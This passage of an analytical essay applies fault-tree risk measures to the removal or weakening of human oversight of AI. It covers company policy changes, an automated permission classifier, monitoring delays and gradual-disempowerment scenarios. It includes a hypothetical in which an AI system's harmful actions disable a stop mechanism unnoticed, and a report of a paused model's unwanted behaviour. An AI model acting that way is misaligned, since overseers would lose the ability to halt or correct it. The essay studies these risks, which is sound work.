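The first concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy because it was difficult to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments were acting slowly, and one company could hardly meet the higher-level requirements alone. The new version introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals.

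Whether this counts as a removal of oversight is debatable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, stress that the company did not lower any protection already in place. The previous policy also let Anthropic reduce its protections if competitors lacked similar ones, and Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. They still believe that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public scrutiny. According to the policy's update log, Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

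In fault-tree terms, the commitment was a safeguard that someone weakened. Its failure probability was well above 0 before the change and is below 1 after it. For example, if the chance of a pause when one was needed fell from 30% to 10%, the failure probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9. These figures are invented, and counting past cases could not supply the real ones. The Risk Reports are not a direct substitute for the commitment. They are more like a reviewer than a stop mechanism, because a report can reveal a danger but somebody still has to act on it.

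The policy's history is otherwise a good source for step 2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, each with a date. The log covers additions as well as cuts. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request external review of Risk Reports. The log also records that in October 2024 Anthropic disclosed it had completed a set of evaluations three days after the end of a three-month interval, and that it extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. An analyst can date that change exactly but cannot tell from the log how much more would go unnoticed in six months than in three.

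The second record, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), concerns a model designed to work by itself for long periods. OpenAI reports that it paused internal access after unwanted behaviour that its earlier evaluations had not revealed, and later restored limited access. By then it had added a monitor that examines the whole course of a session, can pause it, and alerts the user, who decides whether to continue. This was the reverse of a removal, since access returned with more oversight than before.

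OpenAI gives no date for the pause and says only that the restoration came "several weeks" before the article, so an analyst cannot calculate how long the model ran without the monitor. The company tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier cases. It reports that they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all low severity, but it does not state the number of cases or the share the monitor missed. It also keeps adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, and each adjustment could change the failure probability. After an alert, the outcome depends on the user's judgement, and there is no error rate for that either.

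The third change is the best documented. From 14 August 2026, auto mode was the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, so the classifier replaced the permission prompt. Users who had set their own default kept it unless they agreed to switch, and Enterprise customers had to opt in for the time being. If the classifier repeatedly blocks the agent's actions, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission.

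| Change | Date | Named replacement | Failure probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment | 24 February 2026 | Risk Reports and a roadmap | Not published |
| OpenAI restores access to a paused model | Some weeks before 20 July 2026 | Monitoring of whole sessions, added to existing safeguards | Not published |
| Anthropic replaces permission prompts by default | 14 August 2026 | Automated classifier | 0.86 and 0.11, in a test |

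Only the third record has figures for step 4, and they suggest that removing the human safeguard reduced the risk of the one top event Anthropic tested. The experiment did not measure other functions that a person at a prompt may serve, such as noticing that the agent has misunderstood the task. None of the three records includes the rate of harmful attempts, so an analyst could compare configurations but not calculate expected harm.

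Changes that users make themselves are even harder to trace. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. These users had given up approval before Anthropic changed the default, and no public log contains the dates. Auto mode ignores the broadest of their rules, so switching to it would restore a safeguard for a user who had stopped checking but remove one for a careful user. An investigator would need the organisation's settings history to know which had happened.

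## Where gradual loss of control departs from the fault-tree model

The calculations so far assume that the top event is clearly defined, each safeguard either works or fails, the fault tree keeps the same structure throughout the period it covers, and removing one safeguard does not make removing another more likely. These assumptions are reasonable for two reviewers and a stop mechanism over a few months. Writers on gradual disempowerment describe a process in which all four could fail, and some safety researchers have set fault trees aside for that reason. The last assumption matters most for ranking removals, because a decision that leads to further removals can do far more damage than its importance in the original tree suggests.

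### Deciding what counts as losing control

A fault tree needs a top event that an analyst can recognise when it occurs, but people define loss of control in different ways. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two prominent definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. Suppose the invented company switches off C, its only means of halting the AI system. It has lost control at once under the EU definition, but not under the report's definition as long as it can switch C back on.

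*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* adds a time limit. It counts control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI system makes inside a company in time to prevent serious harm. This definition comes closest to a usable top event because an analyst can ask whether it holds for a particular change and deadline, though they would still have to put a number on "reliably".

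In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that most of this literature discusses loss of control without defining control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals whose achievement is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This requires four things: setting and revising goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with disturbances; and subsystems whose goals fit the overall ones. People can lose control in this sense without any AI system gaining it, and AI far below superintelligence can cause the loss.

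On this account, control comes in degrees and depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The company's managers might meet every sales target without anyone reviewing the AI system, and so control what they care about, while the customers the system harms do not. An investigator therefore has to decide whose control the top event describes.

The choice of top event can change the ranking. Suppose investigators care whether anyone notices a harmful action, not whether anyone stops it. The top event is then that A and B both miss the action, which has a probability of 0.01. Removing A raises that probability to 0.1. Removing C doesn't change it, so C's RAW is 1, compared with 91 for the original top event. In *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, Karanta suggests combining an item's importance over several top events.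 The analyst would then have to choose how much weight to give each one.

Gradual disempowerment is even harder to define. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay wealthy but lose their influence over economic decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. There may be no specific day on which either begins. They propose tracking figures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and a limit on such a figure could serve as a top event. But they list where the critical thresholds lie as an open research question, so for now any limit would be somewhat arbitrary.

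### Safeguards that weaken without a decision

The two-state assumption causes little trouble by itself, since an analyst can represent a weakened safeguard by raising its failure probability. It is harder to detect that the probability has changed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how this could happen to a stop mechanism. As companies and armed forces come to rely on AI, halting it does more and more damage, just as shutting off a power grid would cause immense losses. C might still work 999 times in 1,000. But if managers overrode it three times in ten, because a halt would stop all deliveries, the risk would rise from 0.01099 to 0.308 with both reviewers still at work and no removal on record.

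Hendrycks and colleagues also expect people to lose the skills they would need to take charge again. The earlier calculations assumed that a restored reviewer is as good as before. If the company has dropped both reviews and brings A back the next month, the risk falls from 1 to 0.1009. If it waits five years and A now catches only half of the harmful actions, the risk falls to about 0.5. A removal can therefore become harder to undo over time, and an investigator who scores it by the benefit of reversing it would score it lower the longer it had lasted.

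Karanta generalises Birnbaum importance to items with more than two states, defining it as the risk at a variable's worst possible value minus the risk at its best. Reviewer A could be working normally, overloaded or absent, with total risks of 0.01099, 0.03097 and 0.1009 respectively. A's importance is then 0.1009 − 0.01099 = 0.0899. Unlike the ordinary Birnbaum importance of 0.0999, this measure compares A's absence with the best reviewer the company actually had, which is closer to what someone investigating a removal wants to know.

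### When one removal leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative, and an army made up of people can refuse an order. If AI takes over the work, the influence people have through their work disappears, and their deliberate influence probably weakens too.

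In fault-tree terms, losing one of the three systems as a safeguard makes the others more likely to fail, so they back one another up less reliably than reviewers A and B do. If the economy stopped serving people, for instance, the state could redistribute the profits. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden onto the state, which would then hold economic power over citizens who no longer fund it. They also argue that one system can influence another in harmful ways, citing the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to shape policy and public attitudes.

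Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar loop inside organisations. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, an organisation needs more AI to keep up, and closer oversight only shows that people are too slow. Each decision to use more AI saves time or money and seems sensible at the time. At the invented company, dropping A's review might speed up the work until everyone is waiting for B. The managers would then have a stronger reason to drop B's review too.

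Suppose that if the company keeps A, there is a 0.1 chance that it later removes B. If it removes A, that chance rises to 0.5. C stays in place. The expected risk is then:

keeping A: 0.9 × 0.01099 + 0.1 × 0.1009 = 0.020

removing A: 0.5 × 0.1009 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.550

Removing A therefore raises the expected risk by 0.53. How much of this comes from feedback becomes clear when the chance of removing B is held fixed:

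| Chance of removing B if A stays | Chance of removing B if A goes | Effect of removing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.171 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.530 |

The figure in the top row comes from the calculations in earlier sections. Allowing for the chance that the company removes B for unrelated reasons raises it to 0.17. The other 0.36 comes from feedback. Removing A adds 0.4 to the chance that B is removed too, and this is multiplied by the 0.899 that B's removal adds when A is already gone.

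Feedback matters more here than A's error rate. If A missed three harmful actions in ten instead of one, the effect of removing A would fall only from 0.53 to 0.49. If removing A left the chance of removing B at 0.1 instead of raising it to 0.5, the effect would fall from 0.53 to 0.17. An analyst with limited time should therefore study how the company makes its decisions before trying to measure A's error rate more precisely. However, the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 are invented, and a company's past decisions may be too few to estimate them.

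Feedback also changes the ranking after the event. Suppose an investigator finds both reviewers gone and C still in place. Counted in the order they happened, A's removal added 0.090 to the risk and B's added 0.899. The but-for test without feedback gives 0.899 for each. With feedback, keeping A might have kept B in place as well. Of every 100 companies that remove A, 50 go on to remove B, and 10 would have removed B anyway. Assuming that removing A never protects B, A's removal led to B's in 40 of those 50 cases. Keeping A would then have reduced the risk by 0.971 on average, compared with 0.899 for keeping B, so A's removal ranks first.

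This argument depends on evidence that the decision to remove A led to the decision to remove B. The investigator has such evidence if B's manager cited the backlog that followed A's removal. But if the same cost-cutting programme planned both removals from the start, keeping A would not have saved B, and the programme belongs at the top of the list.

### Removals that provoke resistance

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for considering only feedback that makes matters worse. One of his two main cases is Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which he argues depicts a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Drawing on history, he suggests that people interpret a new technology, organise for or against it, and sometimes change its course. He lists several mechanisms that the scenarios leave out, including mobilisation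 and counter-mobilisation, differences between political regimes, and reactance, which is people's tendency to resist when they feel their freedom is threatened.

In the running example, resistance would reverse the sign of the feedback. If removing A alarmed people so much that nobody dared to remove B, the effect of removing A would be 0.081 instead of 0.53. If there were also an even chance that protests brought A back, the effect would be about 0.036. In a small real case of a problem leading to more oversight, OpenAI restored access to a paused model in 2026 only after adding a monitor.

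The criticism is not entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing economic power to influence policy and opinion, and that countries that restrained AI would fall behind those that did not. They also discuss measures to strengthen human influence. The dispute is therefore more about whether resistance would succeed than whether it would occur, and neither side offers an estimate. This is a serious gap for an analyst, because the effect of the same removal ranges from 0.04 to 0.53 depending on the answer.

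Jedlička also notes that people can make a belief true by acting on it, as when a rumour of insolvency starts a run on a sound bank. A published importance ranking of safeguards could work the same way. If managers read that reviewer A has the lowest RAW, A's review becomes the obvious one to cut, and staff who read the same table might defend it harder. The probability of each removal would then depend partly on the analysis.

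### Damage that spreads

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive kind is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions include manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses. Researchers usually class them as social or ethical risks and discuss them separately from existential risks. Kasirzadeh argues that this separation hides how social and ethical risks could become existential.

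Her account fits a fault tree better than gradual disempowerment does, because it ends with a trigger and a collapse. The trigger corresponds to the initiating event in PRA, and lost resilience to safeguards that are already gone. A modest shock can then be fatal, just as an attempted harmful action always succeeds once the company has removed both reviewers. Her claim that failures cascade from one system to another is harder to model, since an ordinary tree treats each attempt as independent of earlier ones.

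The fault tree would not capture the effect of a small change to the example. Suppose the AI system attempts one harmful action a month, and one in ten successful attempts disables C without anyone noticing. Once C is disabled, every attempt succeeds.

| Reviewers at work | Harmful actions in a year, no cascade | Harmful actions in a year, with cascade |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| B only | 1.21 | 1.79 |

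Removing A adds about 1.08 harmful actions a year without the cascade and 1.59 with it. It also raises the chance of losing C within the year from 1.3% to 11.5%. The investigator would find that C was disabled but that nobody had decided to disable it, even though removing A's review had made the loss of C almost nine times as likely.

In this case the analyst knows in advance how the damage could spread, but in a real organisation the structure itself may change. After losing A, for instance, B might start reading an AI-written summary instead of the full record. If the summary leaves out one harmful action in five, B's miss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.28, and the tree needs a new basic event. An analyst looking back can redraw the tree at each date if the records are good enough, but to look ahead they must guess how people will cope with each removal.

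### The systems-theory critique

The objection that accidents arise from normal work predates the debate about AI. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in the 1990s that pressure to save money and effort gradually moves everyday practice towards the limits of safe operation. Many people make locally reasonable decisions, and eventually an ordinary variation in someone's work sets off an accident. If that variation were prevented, a different one might still set off the accident.

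Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. In this model, an accident happens when a system's controllers fail to keep it within its constraints, which is possible even when every component works as designed. In the associated method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst names the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, draws the control loops, and works out what could cause each unsafe control action.

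At the invented company, the managers are controllers too, because they decide which safeguards operate. Dropping B's review when A's is already gone is an unsafe control action, and so is failing to restore A's first. The analyst would ask why a manager might do either, and might find that nobody tells B's manager about changes to A's review. That finding would lead to a requirement that every proposal to drop a review state who will still be checking. A fault tree shows that losing both reviewers is dangerous, but STPA is better at finding how a sensible manager could cause that loss.

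Barrett and colleagues use the method to compile prompts about how AI could break each part of a control loop: the controller's decision rule, its model of the process, the sensors, the actuators, and the delays between them. They demonstrate the prompts on a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agents monitor chats. They cover only a simple loop and leave for later any system that has no single controller, mixes human and AI controllers, or lets AI modify its own training. Gradual disempowerment would involve at least a system with no single controller, so the method does not yet cover the case where it is most needed.

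*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* combines STPA with two related methods, one for published plans and one for the variation in everyday work. It examines a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents and finds about 50 gaps in the published rules. One document names who can expand a deployment, but none names who can pause or restrict it. Reviewers assess each code change, but the documents don't assign anyone to check the changes' cumulative effect. Companies may have assigned these responsibilities without publishing them. The analysis also points to a 30-minute monitoring delay, which could be too long for an AI system that acts in seconds. A reviewer who spots every harm could still respond too late, so the relevant failure probability has to include late responses.

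The analysis produces a list of hazards, scenarios and requirements rather than a numerical ranking, and the paper accepts that different analysts would draw different control structures from the same sources. It avoids probabilities because there is no agreed way to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how AI systems tend to behave are immature. It rejects fault trees in particular because they trace accidents to failed components and assume a clear triggering event.

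These reasons are strong for the loss of control as a whole but weaker for a single harmful action at one company, where the top event is clear and tests can supply at least some error rates. The tree is also not limited to broken parts, since a basic event can be a missing safeguard or a late response. But it can include only interactions that someone has already thought of. An investigator could therefore use STPA to find which functions a decision removed, then use the tree to calculate how much each one mattered.

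### Importance measures that include time

Other researchers have kept the importance measures and extended the fault-tree model. Karanta uses the dynamic flowgraph methodology, in which variables can take several values, change from one time step to the next, and influence one another in loops. The counterpart of a minimal cut set is a combination of variable values at particular times that leads to the top event. All four standard measures then have equivalents.

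Karanta's example is a nuclear reactor on a spacecraft that fails to shut down when its fuel is too hot. Seven combinations can cause this, and their probabilities are invented. Fuel temperature has an FV of 1 because it appears in all seven, and the temperature sensor has an FV of 0.915. The sensor ranks first by Birnbaum importance, with 0.0071 against 0.0033 for fuel temperature. The measures therefore disagree in a dynamic model too, as they did over reviewer A and the stop mechanism.

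The feedback calculation for the company can take this form, with the decision about A at the first time step and the decision about B at the second. The importance of A's removal is the expected risk with the removal minus the expected risk without it, or 0.53. If there is a 0.1 chance that A has already been removed, the same calculation gives 0.17 for B's removal. The reviewers are identical, and the earlier decision ranks higher only because it affects the later one. The analyst must supply that effect as a conditional probability, whereas Karanta's worked example assumes that the values are independent. Karanta also notes that no formal method yet exists for choosing how many time steps are enough.

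Importance measures can also account for time. *Development of Risk Importance Measures for Dynamic PRA Based on Risk Triplet* (Zheng, Tamaki and colleagues, 2024) ranks events in a reactor accident by how much they change the accident's frequency, timing and consequences. The timing measure is the expected time until the accident, divided by the expected time if a given event has occurred. A high value means the event leaves people less time to respond. The paper calculates these measures from simulated accidents instead of cut sets.

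If the AI system attempts one harmful action a month, the expected wait before one goes ahead is 91 months. Without A, the wait is 9.9 months. The timing measure is 9.18, the same as A's RAW, because the monthly risk stays constant over time in both cases. If the company, after removing A, also has a 5% chance each month of dropping B's review, the wait falls to 6.9 months and the measure rises to 13.3. RAW calculated on the day of A's removal would still be 9.18.

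Zheng and colleagues sampled 1.34 million accident sequences for a boiling water reactor that had lost all its power. They could do so because a physics program calculates what happens in the reactor after each failure, and a machine-learning model trained to imitate that program supplied the results for many of the runs. No comparable program exists for the decisions of a company, let alone a society. An analyst can simulate such decisions, but the simulation's rules would mostly be assumptions about how people behave.

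### Disempowerment as a chain of steps

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break the problem into stages without simulating it. They distinguish extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. In their four-stage path to disempowerment, AI takes over important authority, people lose meaningful influence, the realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. Each transition needs its own evidence, so showing that companies delegate a great deal to AI does not show that people could never take the authority back.

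An analyst could assign a conditional probability to each stage and multiply them. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimate, so these figures are invented. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that authority passes to AI, a 0.2 chance that people then lose meaningful influence, and a 0.1 chance that they then lose every way of restoring it, making the loss permanent. The probability of the whole chain is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01.

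| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority passes to AI | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| People lose meaningful influence | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Ways of restoring it disappear | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

Fussell-Vesely importance cannot rank the stages because the outcome requires all of them. Risk reduction worth is undefined for each stage, since blocking any one reduces the probability of the outcome to zero. Risk achievement worth does rank them, but in a single chain it is only 1 divided by the stage's own probability. Still, the earlier losses are not final while people can restore their influence, so the means of restoration deserve the most protection.

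The chain also has limits. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that blocking one path does not resolve the overall risk, because other paths may lead to the same endpoint or share its weaknesses. The chain also runs in one direction, whereas in the feedback argument a loss of influence makes it easier to hand over more authority. An analyst could represent this feedback by repeating the stages over several time steps, with probabilities that depend on what has already happened, but the number of probabilities to estimate would grow quickly.

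### Which removals the model can represent

| Kind of loss | Can an event model represent it? |
|---|---|
| A dated decision ends a named safeguard | Yes, by setting its failure probability to 1 |
| A safeguard weakens through workload, delay or reluctance to use it | Yes, if someone notices and can estimate the new failure probability |
| A harmful action disables a safeguard | Yes, with time steps |
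| One removal makes another more or less likely | Yes, if the analyst can estimate how much |
| People lose the skills to take over again | Partly, as a lower catch rate after restoration |
| People lose influence because nobody needs their work | Only where the analyst can name the check that their work provided |
| People's goals change, so that they no longer want the control they gave up | No |

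The second-to-last row covers much of what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, and the answer there depends on scale. Suppose a clerk at the company pays out refunds and would query a suspicious batch, although no rule requires it. If the AI system starts paying refunds directly, that check disappears, and the company's list of removed safeguards will not include it. An investigator who interviews the staff could still find the check and add it to the tree. Doing the same for a whole society would mean listing every official, soldier and employee who might have refused to go along with something, and estimating how often each would have refused.

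Changes in people's goals can also change what a fault tree's top event means. Chin and colleagues count the ability to set and revise goals as part of control, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reshape culture as well as work. If the company's managers came to regard unreviewed actions as normal, they would stop seeing some of them as harmful, and the recorded number of harmful actions would fall. The fault tree would still calculate the probability of its top event correctly, but that event would no longer include some actions the managers once considered harmful.
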